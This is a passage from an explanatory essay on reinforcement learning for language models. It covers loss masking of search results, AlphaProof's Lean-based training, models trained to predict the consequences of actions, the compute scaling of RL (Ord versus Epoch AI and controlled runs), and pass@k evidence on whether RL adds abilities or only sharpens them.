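When the observation is text, this is the same calculation as in pretraining, except that the next token comes from the environment instead of from something a person wrote. The formula has no advantage term, so the model can learn as much from a failed attempt as from a successful one. It also learns from every token of the observation. If a 200-token error message carried half a bit per token, it would supply 100 bits, while the score supplies at most one.

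A self-contained mathematics problem gives this formula nothing to work on, because the model writes every token itself. The software could still train the model to predict its own text, but the average update would be zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]=\sum_o\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(o\mid q)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The average is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient. So DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from its mathematics problems only through the scores. The same was largely true of its programming problems, because the tests ran after the model had finished writing and affected it only through the reward.

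### Search results and program output

An agent that searches the web or runs code does see text it didn't write. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer factual questions using a search engine. When the model lacks a fact, it writes a query between two markers. The software sends the query to the search engine, inserts the passages that come back, and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches its search limit. The model earns a reward only if its answer matches the stored one.

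Each attempt therefore mixes tokens the model wrote with tokens it retrieved. Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved ones out of the update, which researchers call loss masking. In the notation used earlier for GRPO, the contribution of attempt $i$ becomes

$$L_i=\frac{1}{\sum_t I(o_{i,t})}\sum_t I(o_{i,t})\,\ell_{i,t}$$

where $I$ is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a retrieved one. They say masking keeps training stable. *R1-Searcher* (2025), a similar project, also masks the documents, since its developers don't intend the model to produce them. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) explains the worry more fully. Updating on retrieved text would teach the model to generate outside content, when the aim is to teach it when and how to search.

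Masking the search engine's tokens follows from the policy gradient itself. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of the model's tokens and the search engine's tokens. Changing the weights changes only the probabilities of the model's tokens, so the gradient contains no term for the search engine's. Masking is therefore not proof of Sutton's complaint, even though it discards the only part of the attempt that came from the world.

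An unmasked update would treat each retrieved page as if the model had written it and would weight it by the attempt's advantage. In the earlier example of eight attempts with two correct, a page in a wrong attempt would get an advantage of −0.58, so the update would lower the probability of text that the search engine actually returned. Training a transition model requires raising that probability, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

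*ZeroSearch* (2025), which trained models with a simulated search engine, tested the effect of masking the search results during training on a 3-billion-weight Llama model. The model averaged 36.07 over seven sets of questions with masking and 34.53 without it. *SSRL* (2025) found that masking helped even when the model wrote the search results itself, so masking does not help only because the text comes from outside the model. Both results suggest that reward-weighted updates on search results hurt performance. Neither comparison tests whether a model would gain from learning to predict what it will see, which is what Sutton proposes.

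The retrieved pages do influence the weights indirectly. Each token the model writes depends on everything before it, so the reward strengthens ways of reading a page that led to correct answers. Jin and colleagues report that a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained this way scored 41% higher on average than standard retrieval methods, and a 3-billion-weight one scored 20% higher.

But the model learns how to use a search engine. If a page reports that a company has replaced its chief executive, the update can make the model better at picking out the new name from pages like it. It does not directly train the model to expect that news. Because OpenAI keeps its training methods secret, outsiders can't tell whether its models learn anything more from what they observe.

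### AlphaProof

Mathematics can also become an interactive environment if the model writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A proof consists of tactics, commands that transform the goal, meaning whatever remains to be proved. For example, if the goal is to show that a formula holds for every whole number, the model can use a tactic that applies induction. The checker then replaces the goal with two smaller ones: to show that the formula holds for zero, and that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. If a tactic doesn't apply, the checker rejects it. The model can therefore see the result of each step as it goes.

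AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton cite as an early sign of the era of experience, combines a language model with the AlphaZero algorithm. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), its network takes the current state of a proof and assigns a probability to each possible tactic. The system then searches a tree in which each successful tactic leads to a new state. When a tactic splits a goal in two, both parts must be proved, so the search first explores the one the network estimates to be harder. These estimates come from a value function, which GRPO does not use.

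Silver and Sutton say the system was first trained on about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. That was far too few problems for a system that learns by practice. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the team got more by training a version of the company's Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, starting from about a million problems. Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025), a summary of the paper DeepMind later published in *Nature*, gives the number of formal statements as 80 million.

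Some of the translations were wrong. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a blog post by a writer who follows AI and mathematics, points out that this hardly mattered, because a mistranslated problem is still a problem to practise on. AlphaProof also tried to both prove and disprove each statement, so it could learn from false ones. Whenever the checker accepted a proof, the software used it to reinforce the network, which could then solve harder problems. Silver and Sutton say AlphaProof generated a hundred million more proofs this way, a thousand for every one that people had written.

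For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. For problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested many candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others.

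AlphaProof was still training during those days. It generated variations of the contest problem it was working on, tried to prove them, and reinforced its network with each success until it could solve the original. Lemmata explains that these weight changes applied only to that problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes this test-time training as one of two ideas behind the system's strength, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that an extension of another prover, Kimina-Prover, also uses it.

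Sutton wants an agent to learn about the particular part of the world it finds itself in. AlphaProof's learning from variations of a problem resembles this only up to a point, because AlphaProof made up the variations itself and had no use for what it learned once the problem was solved. Whether learning has to continue indefinitely to count is a separate dispute.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who helped to mark AlphaProof's proofs, found it very impressive that a program could produce one of the non-obvious constructions. Lemmata agrees that AlphaProof found the key idea in a problem of medium difficulty, but describes its solution to the hardest problem as a grind through a long list of cases, without the general results about the function that a person would normally prove first. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that can try a very large number of steps and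 find out at once which are legal.

AlphaProof comes closest to having all four of Sutton's parts, but it doesn't need to learn a transition model, because Lean computes the exact result of each tactic. Sutton had this kind of "standard planning" in mind when he set mathematics apart from the empirical world. AlphaProof's search, like *VinePPO*, depends on going back to try a different step, which someone negotiating with a client usually can't do.

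Some later provers use the checker's replies differently, reading them as text much as a programmer reads error messages. One is Numina-Lean-Agent, which *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* describes as Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding assistant, with added tools for working in Lean. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Numina-Lean-Agent and another system, AxiomProver, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a difficult competition for university students.

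*NanoProof* (2026) keeps the tree search but uses less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing. Its developers extracted 92,927 proofs from Lean's main library, broken down step by step, and used them to prepare the prover. It solved 50.8% of the problems in MiniF2F, a standard test set, with 16 attempts at each.

### Training a model to predict consequences

Some researchers do train language models on observations. The largest published example is Meta's 32-billion-weight Code World Model (*CWM*, 2025). Its developers argue that models usually learn code like any other text, from left to right, and so learn what code looks like but not what it does. They added a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model predicts what happens when code runs.

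Most of this material came from a program that ran Python functions and recorded the local variables after each line. If a function sets a total to zero and then adds 2 and 5 to it, the model sees the code and has to predict that the total is 0, then 2, then 7. If it predicts 6 at the end, the update corrects it toward 7, a value that comes from the Python interpreter rather than from someone's account of the code. The developers traced more than 120 million functions. They also had another language model retell traces in ordinary English and kept about 75 million retellings that ended in the correct result.

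The rest came from agents working on real software. In some tasks, the developers broke a working program, for instance by swapping two variables, and told an agent to repair it. In others, the agent had to fix bugs that users had reported. These tasks produced 3 million records of agents editing files, running commands and reading the results. The developers kept the failures, since an agent's mistakes also show how a computer responds. They trained the model to predict the computer's responses as well as the agent's actions, but masked a random half of the responses because the responses were so repetitive.

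The finished model scored 94.3% on the part of the CruxEval test that asks what a short Python function will return. It scored 76.0% on AIME 2024, though it had also had extensive reinforcement learning by then. These scores reflect the whole training process, so they don't show how much the traces contributed, and the developers call their evidence early. One of their examples is more suggestive. Without being directly trained to do so, the model wrote a solution to a programming problem, made up some inputs, predicted the outputs, and compared its predictions with what the program actually produced.

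The model's own actions play little part in this, however. People or other language models wrote the traced functions, and two other models, from Meta's Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family, produced the agent records. The targets are therefore real consequences of actions that other people or models took.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, get closer to Sutton's idea because their model chooses the actions. They begin with records of experts carrying out tasks such as booking a flight on a website. At each point in a record, the model proposes several actions that the expert did not take. The software runs them and saves each result, such as a changed page or an error message about an invalid date. The model then learns to predict the results, using the surprise formula above and no reward. The training data also includes the results of the experts'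 actions, which the model's own trials can outnumber by up to ten to one. Afterwards the model trains on the experts' choices in the usual way.

This should help because an imitator sooner or later makes a mistake no expert made. It then faces a page that none of its examples covered, makes another mistake, and drifts further from what the experts did. A model that has practised predicting the results of its own wrong clicks has at least seen such pages. Zhang and colleagues tested the method in eight environments, including websites, simulated rooms and software tools. They report that it beat imitation alone in all eight, and that it matched or beat imitation with half the expert data or less. Where a verifier was available, reinforcement learning also worked substantially better when it started from a model trained this way. This last result supports Sutton's view that prediction and reward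 serve different purposes.

Their other version relies more on people. The model is given the results of the expert's action and of its own alternatives, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and trains on that explanation. The results come from the environment, but the expert's choice still defines the right action. Even in the first version, the model explores one step away from paths that experts chose and does not find its own way through a task.

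By 2026 other researchers were using the method as a baseline. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) rebuilt it without the expert records, for a fair comparison with GRPO. The untrained model attempted each task four times, and the software took three pairs of action and result from the best-scoring attempt. Keeping only the best attempt discards many of the failures, where an agent's expectations are most likely to be wrong. A weak result from this version would therefore be poor evidence against the original idea, or against Meta's approach, which deliberately kept failures.

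The self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues uses error messages to adjust how much credit each of the model's own tokens gets, but doesn't train the model to predict those messages.

### Whether surprise changes the model

Patel began the interview by claiming that a system must build a model of the world to imitate trillions of tokens of text, and that language models are the best world models in AI. Sutton answered that the people being imitated have models of the world but the language models do not, and that a language model does not change when something unexpected happens.

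Sutton's description doesn't fit all of pretraining. Much online text records events, such as a command followed by the computer's output or a question followed by another person's answer. When a model wrongly predicts the computer's output, the update corrects its expectation of what the command does. The next token in such a passage is what the world returned, whereas Sutton told Patel that it is what the model ought to say. Still, the model did not choose the command, so it cannot try the one whose result it is least sure of. Sutton thinks an agent's reward should include something for understanding its environment better, which would encourage it to seek out such cases, but Search-R1 rewards only the right answer.

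Patel is also right that models respond to surprise while they work. An agent that expects its program to run and gets an error message will usually change the program, which meets Silver and Sutton's definition of learning. Sutton's point is stronger as a claim about the weights. In reinforcement learning with masked observations, surprise has no effect of its own on the update. Two successful attempts in the same group get the same credit, even if one went as the model expected and the other surprised it repeatedly.

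But this follows from the loss that researchers chose, not from the use of a language model. Meta's model and the agents of Zhang and colleagues do change when their predictions turn out wrong, through the same calculation that pretraining uses. The evidence doesn't yet establish how much a model gains from this, or how far it helps outside software. Software environments follow fixed rules, and a program can easily reset them. To avoid the extra computing, Zhang and colleagues also leave out the planning that Silver and Sutton want from a world model, and rely on practice in prediction to improve the agent's choices indirectly.

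Sutton's own test case was a user's unexpected reply. A company could train its model to predict how a particular user actually replies to what it said, which no code interpreter or proof checker can work out in advance. The model would learn from its wrong predictions about people, but the update would still come in a separate training run, after the conversation had ended.

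## How many attempts and how much computing the training takes

A model that learns little from each score can compensate by making more attempts, but each attempt takes computing. The limits on the information in each score don't determine how much computing a given improvement takes, so someone has to measure it. The companies with the longest training runs publish very little about them.

### What OpenAI's charts imply

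In October 2025 Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, worked out an estimate from charts that OpenAI had released to present its own models. The announcement of o1 included two graphs of accuracy on AIME. One plots accuracy against the computing OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning. The other plots it against inference, the computing a model uses to answer a question, which grows with the length of its reasoning. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a hundredfold increase. The points lie close to a straight line in each, so

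$$P=P_0+s\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_0}$$

where $P$ is the accuracy at computing $C$, $P_0$ is the accuracy at the starting amount $C_0$, and $s$ is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase.

Using 100 times more computing for inference raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Using 100 times more for training raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord treats the gain per tenfold increase in training as half that for inference. On that basis, gaining 60 points takes 10,000 times more computing for training, compared with 100 times more for inference.

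Ord checked this against a chart from the launch of o3, which shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as training grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. Without his rounding, the two charts give factors of about 4,300 and 7,400, so 10,000 is a fair round number. But the slope determines an exponent, so a small error in reading it changes the result a great deal.

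If the rule holds, ten times more training should be worth about three times more inference. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needs roughly three times as many tokens to match o3. Ord finds the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5, but he infers GPT-5's extra training from the pattern, so this comparison adds little support for the rule.

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining. Two earlier estimates equate that with 1,000 times more inference, which by Ord's rule equals 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. Early gains were still cheap because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3, so that tenfold increase raises the total cost by about 9%. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies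 the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that point. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase for the industry in his October essay, and allowed for one or two in the version he published in November.

### Why the line might be flatter

Ord linked this poor scaling to the small number of bits in each reward. That explanation has a flaw. Suppose reinforcement learning always needs $k$ times more computing than a more efficient method to learn the same thing. Then

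$$P=P_0+s\log_{10}\frac{C}{kC_0}=P_0-s\log_{10}k+s\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_0}$$

The line moves to the right but keeps its slope. It would be flatter only if the model learned less from each unit of computing as training went on. When a reader pointed this out, Ord agreed that a shortage of information did not quite explain the shape of the charts.

Longer attempts might explain part of it. The length of R1-Zero's attempts grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, the total number of tokens grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times more computing allows only ten times more steps. If accuracy also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of computing is half what it would be with attempts of constant length.

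That accounts for a factor of two, but Ord estimates a factor of three, since reinforcement learning needs six tenfold increases in computing where pretraining needs two. Overfitting may account for some of the rest. Computing was at first much cheaper to add than good tasks, so models practised repeatedly on a limited stock of tasks. Companies can correct this by paying for more tasks, and have more reason to as their computing bills rise. The reader who raised the objection guessed that the factor would end up at 1.5 to 2. Matching a GPT-sized jump would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning, instead of 1,000,000.

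In February 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published a broader reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* It accepts that, for tasks a model can already do, extra inference often seems a better use of computing than extra training. But it treats the 10,000-fold figure as weak evidence, because Ord had read slopes off a few points on axes without numbers. His November paper partly answers this by reproducing a copy of the o1 chart with the relative amounts of computing marked, though it adds no points. Epoch AI also suspects that OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, so later training probably gets more from the same computing.

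Ord is also concerned about cost after training. He argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting a model use much longer reasoning, which the company pays for every time someone asks a question. Epoch AI replies that the price of a given ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI adds that small models trained to copy larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks, so the real fall may be slower. Its argument makes Ord's worry about the cost of use less serious, but has no bearing on how many attempts the training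 takes.

### Runs that researchers could control

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 100,000 of them, or 3.75% of the computing in its pretraining. Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion weights and about 53,000 mathematics problems. In the standard setting, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems before each update. The researchers set aside 1,000 of the problems and tested the model on them every 100 steps. The share it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

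$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_C$ is the share of problems solved after an amount of computing $C$, and $R_0$ is the share solved at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs.

They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. They also fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family, and it still matched the results when they extended the run to about 45,000.

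These curves are much steeper than Ord's line. By the formula, a model goes from a fifth of its total gain to four-fifths when computing grows by a factor of $16^{1/B}$. Khatri and colleagues report a $B$ of about 2 for the best recipe, so the factor is about four. Ord's 10,000-fold rise from 20% to 80% would correspond to a $B$ of about 0.3, if the curve ran from zero to 100%. But the best recipe's curve soon levels off, at 61%. Khatri and colleagues kept the model and its stock of problems fixed, so a run could reach the limit of what that model could learn from those problems, whereas OpenAI may have changed either as it scaled up. The gap between the fourfold and 10,000-fold increases therefore doesn't show that anyone has made reinforcement learning thousands of times more efficient.

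Khatri and colleagues did find that the training recipe matters, which supports Epoch AI. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, instead of 14,000, slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. The larger Llama model passed the smaller one's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. The number of attempts per problem hardly mattered. They got nearly the same curve with 8, 16, 24 and 32 attempts, using fewer problems per step as the attempts rose.

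A straight line and an S-shaped curve look almost the same over a short range, so long forecasts are risky. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to the first 200 steps of training on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computing. With training on mathematics alone, the model's scores stayed closer to the straight line. With programming problems added, its scores levelled off and the straight line increasingly overestimated them. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and less so for programming and planning. Meta reports smooth straight-line growth for its Muse Spark model, but measured it on the training problems. Ord presumes that OpenAI's straight lines are also the middle of an S-shaped curve. His million-fold figure extends such a line much further than anyone has tested it.

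The slope also depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built small chess models so that they could vary pretraining and post-training with little computing. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, trained them to imitate written-out lines of play, then gave them puzzles with a pass-or-fail reward. The more games a model was pretrained on, the more it gained from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A language model with 1 billion weights showed the same pattern on mathematics as the researchers raised its pretraining from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens.

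Shen and colleagues also calculated how best to divide a budget between the two stages. Reinforcement learning's share rose with the budget, from about 20% where a 50-million-weight model was the best choice to 28% where a 680-million-weight one was. Ord's own numbers lead to a similar answer. If accuracy rises by $s_p$ points for each tenfold increase in pretraining and by $s_r$ for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and the two gains simply add, the best share for reinforcement learning is

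$$\frac{s_r}{s_p+s_r}$$

By Ord's estimate, $s_r$ is a third of $s_p$, so the best share for reinforcement learning is a quarter. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the chess results suggest that the gains don't simply add, and the models were tiny. Still, it can make sense to give a substantial part of the computing to a method that scales three times worse than another.

Straight-line growth on a logarithmic scale also appears outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, with no text to start from. These agents are much closer to what Sutton has in mind. Raw game scores did not rise predictably, so the researchers compared agents on the same levels and gave each an Elo rating, as is done in chess. Ratings rose by about 240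 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in computing. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the computing would beat the other on about four levels in five. So learning from experience also requires multiplying the computing again for each equal gain, though Zheng and colleagues doubt that such a law exists for every environment.

### One problem, many attempts

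Researchers reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem could raise a model's scores on other problems. This does not answer Karpathy's objection to the number of attempts, because the model still attempts the one problem repeatedly. Each repetition takes as much computing as an attempt at a new problem would.

One answer supplies only a few bits of information, however many times the model attempts the problem, so most of what the model uses on other problems must come from pretraining. People disagree about whether improvement on those problems counts as a new ability. Developers can sometimes train a model on very few problems, but that is no reason to think it can learn a skill from one or two tries, as people often seem to.

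### People as the standard of comparison

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that models have made little clear progress in how efficiently they learn, and that most of their gains come from more and better data. He says a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while GRPO has a model make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task.

Most published runs fall at or below the bottom of that range. Cheng and colleagues drew 512 problems per step from a set of 48,000 and had the model attempt each one 16 times, which comes to about 34 attempts per problem after 200 steps. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts at more than 63,000 questions, or fewer than 85 each. A run of 7,400 steps at Khatri and colleagues' standard setting would come to about 110 attempts per problem, and their longest run used larger batches. All these figures are still far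 above one or two attempts per problem.

Patel also compares how much language people and models take in. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. He puts the difference at nearly a million times. DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 74,000 times the human total, so his figure fits only the largest training sets.

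Evolution complicates this comparison, because billions of years of selection shaped a baby's brain. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to contain anything like a pretrained model. It holds about three gigabytes, only 1–2% of which codes for proteins, whereas a leading model's weights take up terabytes. He thinks evolution supplied something closer to the settings of the learning process and its goals. But a small amount of information can replace a great deal of training data, as the experiments with 13 trained numbers showed for a model that already had the right foundation. The genome's size rules out inherited knowledge of most facts, but it doesn't settle how much inherited structure speeds up learning.

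Patel estimates that counting sight, sound and other sensory input would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which removes much of the gap. But he argues that the extra data cannot be what matters, because deaf people and blind people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a similar point about sensory data, then considers another explanation closer to Sutton's, that children choose what to explore and ask about. In theory, a learner that chooses well can need vastly less data than one that takes whatever comes. But children's actual choices do not look especially informative, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

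A third reply is that the brain is bigger, with about 100 trillion connections against Patel's estimate of 5 trillion weights in a leading model. Larger models do learn more from the same data. But in the standard formula for pretraining, one part of a model's error depends on its size and another on its data. Patel calculates that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same error. This assumes that the formula holds far outside the range in which anyone has tested it.

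The fairest comparison is between an educated person and a pretrained model learning a new skill, since each already has prior knowledge. Patel says that someone who already programs doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another language, whereas companies hire hundreds of experts to supply examples for each skill they want a model to have. His evidence is job listings from the firms that do the hiring, and nobody seems to have measured how many examples the models need.

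A student who tries an exercise twice has usually just read the chapter, may see a worked solution afterwards, and can work out why the first try failed, whereas a model in outcome-based training gets a score. A person told only "right" or "wrong" might also need many more tries. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of the learner's ability. It still supports Sutton's argument about the method, because people manage with few attempts partly by using everything else that an attempt reveals.

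Game-playing agents show how much a learned model of the environment can reduce the need for real experience. In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says EfficientZero would probably beat a person at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours. For each step in the real game, EfficientZero plays out dozens of simulated games. It may be more efficient than a person in its use of real experience, but not in its use of computing.

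### Sharing the cost between copies

Patel's essays also set out the defenders' best answer. A company trains a model once and every copy has the result, whereas each person has to learn to program from the beginning and can then work on only one project at a time. Spread over a million users, R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning come to six minutes of GPU time per user. Including pretraining, at the ratio Khatri and colleagues give, the total is less than three hours per user. If the aim is useful work at a reasonable price, the cost per user matters more than the cost per learner, so even a very wasteful training method can pay for itself.

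This answer works for training costs, but copies cannot share the cost of inference. If Ord is right that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer reasoning, users pay for that reasoning with every question, and only falling prices reduce the cost.

The answer also assumes that the attempts are possible. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model identical versions of a software project and have them all try to add the same feature. A thousand agents cannot practise buying things on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Developers build imitation websites instead, which takes a lot of labour, and Patel thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming. Building a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign is even harder to repeat, because each attempt takes months or years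 and nobody can replay it with one decision changed.

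## Whether the training adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards starts with a model that has already learned from human text. The training might enable the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model do reliably what it already did occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. If the training only sharpens, the model's abilities still come from what people wrote, and much of Sutton's critique still holds.

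The experiments that trained only 13 numbers suggested sharpening, since an update that small can hardly contain a new skill. But a small update can still have large effects, so researchers have also tested the question more directly. They let a model attempt each problem many times, before and after training, and count the problems it solves at least once.

### Counting problems solved at least once

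The measure is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and the score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. The trained model solves A in 90% of its attempts and B in 0.1%.

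| Attempts at each problem | Base, A | Base, B | Base, average | Trained, A | Trained, B | Trained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 90% | 0.1% | 45% |
| 8 | 94% | 15% | 55% | 100% | 0.8% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | 99.7% | 100% | 23% | 61% |

A user normally gets one answer, so the trained model is the better choice. But the base model overtakes it when each gets seven attempts and is far ahead at 256. The training made success on A nearly certain and almost eliminated the occasional success on B. A researcher who looked only at single attempts would see the score nearly triple and might conclude that the model had learned something new.

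Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers make a large number of attempts $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and work out how likely it is that $k$ attempts drawn from those $n$ would include a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues applied this test to models that other teams had trained on verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they tested Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion on problem sets ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested two Qwen-based models on programming and one on mathematics questions with pictures.

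Across the tests, the trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, two other trained models started nearly 30% ahead but also lost their lead.

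To follow one model over time, Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved with one attempt and with 256. The new problems also come from Omni-MATH, and MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of the MATH competition set.

| Steps | Training problems, 1 | Training problems, 256 | New problems, 1 | New problems, 256 | MATH-500, 1 | MATH-500, 256 |
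|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After training, the model's single-attempt score on the training problems had more than quadrupled. But the share of those problems it could not solve in 256 attempts had risen slightly from about a third, even though the model had practised on them and the verifier had the answers.

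These numbers are less unfavorable to the trained models than the paper's abstract, which states that base models do better when $k$ is large. At step 150, the trained model was ahead on MATH-500 at 256 attempts and less than a point behind on the new problems. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six beat the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts, by up to 1.2 points, and three beat it on the new problems, by 0.6 points or less. Differences this small could be chance. So with moderate training, the number of solvable problems seems to have stayed about the same.

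The later decline looks more real, but part of it may come from too much practice on too few problems. Each step used 128 problems with 8 attempts at each, so by step 450 the model had attempted each training problem about 230 times. Between steps 150 and 450, its score with one attempt rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, as one would expect if it was overfitting to the training problems.

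Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. A 7-billion-weight Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a series of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses, the number of attempts Yue and colleagues used for AIME, would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, they removed AIME problems that a model could sometimes get right without any reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had answered seven of these correctly, at least five of them with a sound solution. The trained model had answered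 six, four of them with a sound solution. The base model also caught up with the trained model in programming, where a program can hardly pass every test by luck. Guessing therefore probably explains some of the base model's score on AIME but not the overall result.

More fundamentally, it is hard to decide how many attempts are fair. A language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts even an untrained model would write a perfect proof, and no training could ever count as adding anything. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a feasible number. That cutoff is reasonable, but it is a practical one, under which a problem that a model solves once in 200 attempts counts as within its ability and one that it solves once in 20,000 does not.

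Training can reward the model only for successes it happens to produce. If the model succeeds on average once in 200 attempts at a problem, 230 attempts will probably include a success to learn from. If it succeeds once in 20,000, the chance is about 1%. We should therefore expect this method to sharpen existing abilities on any single problem. New ability has to come from what the model learned on other problems.

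Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model with a version that had learned from text written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version did much better, however many attempts the models were allowed. This is awkward for the view that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the answer to Sutton, because imitation was the method that clearly extended the range of problems the model could solve.

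### Rewards from a coin toss

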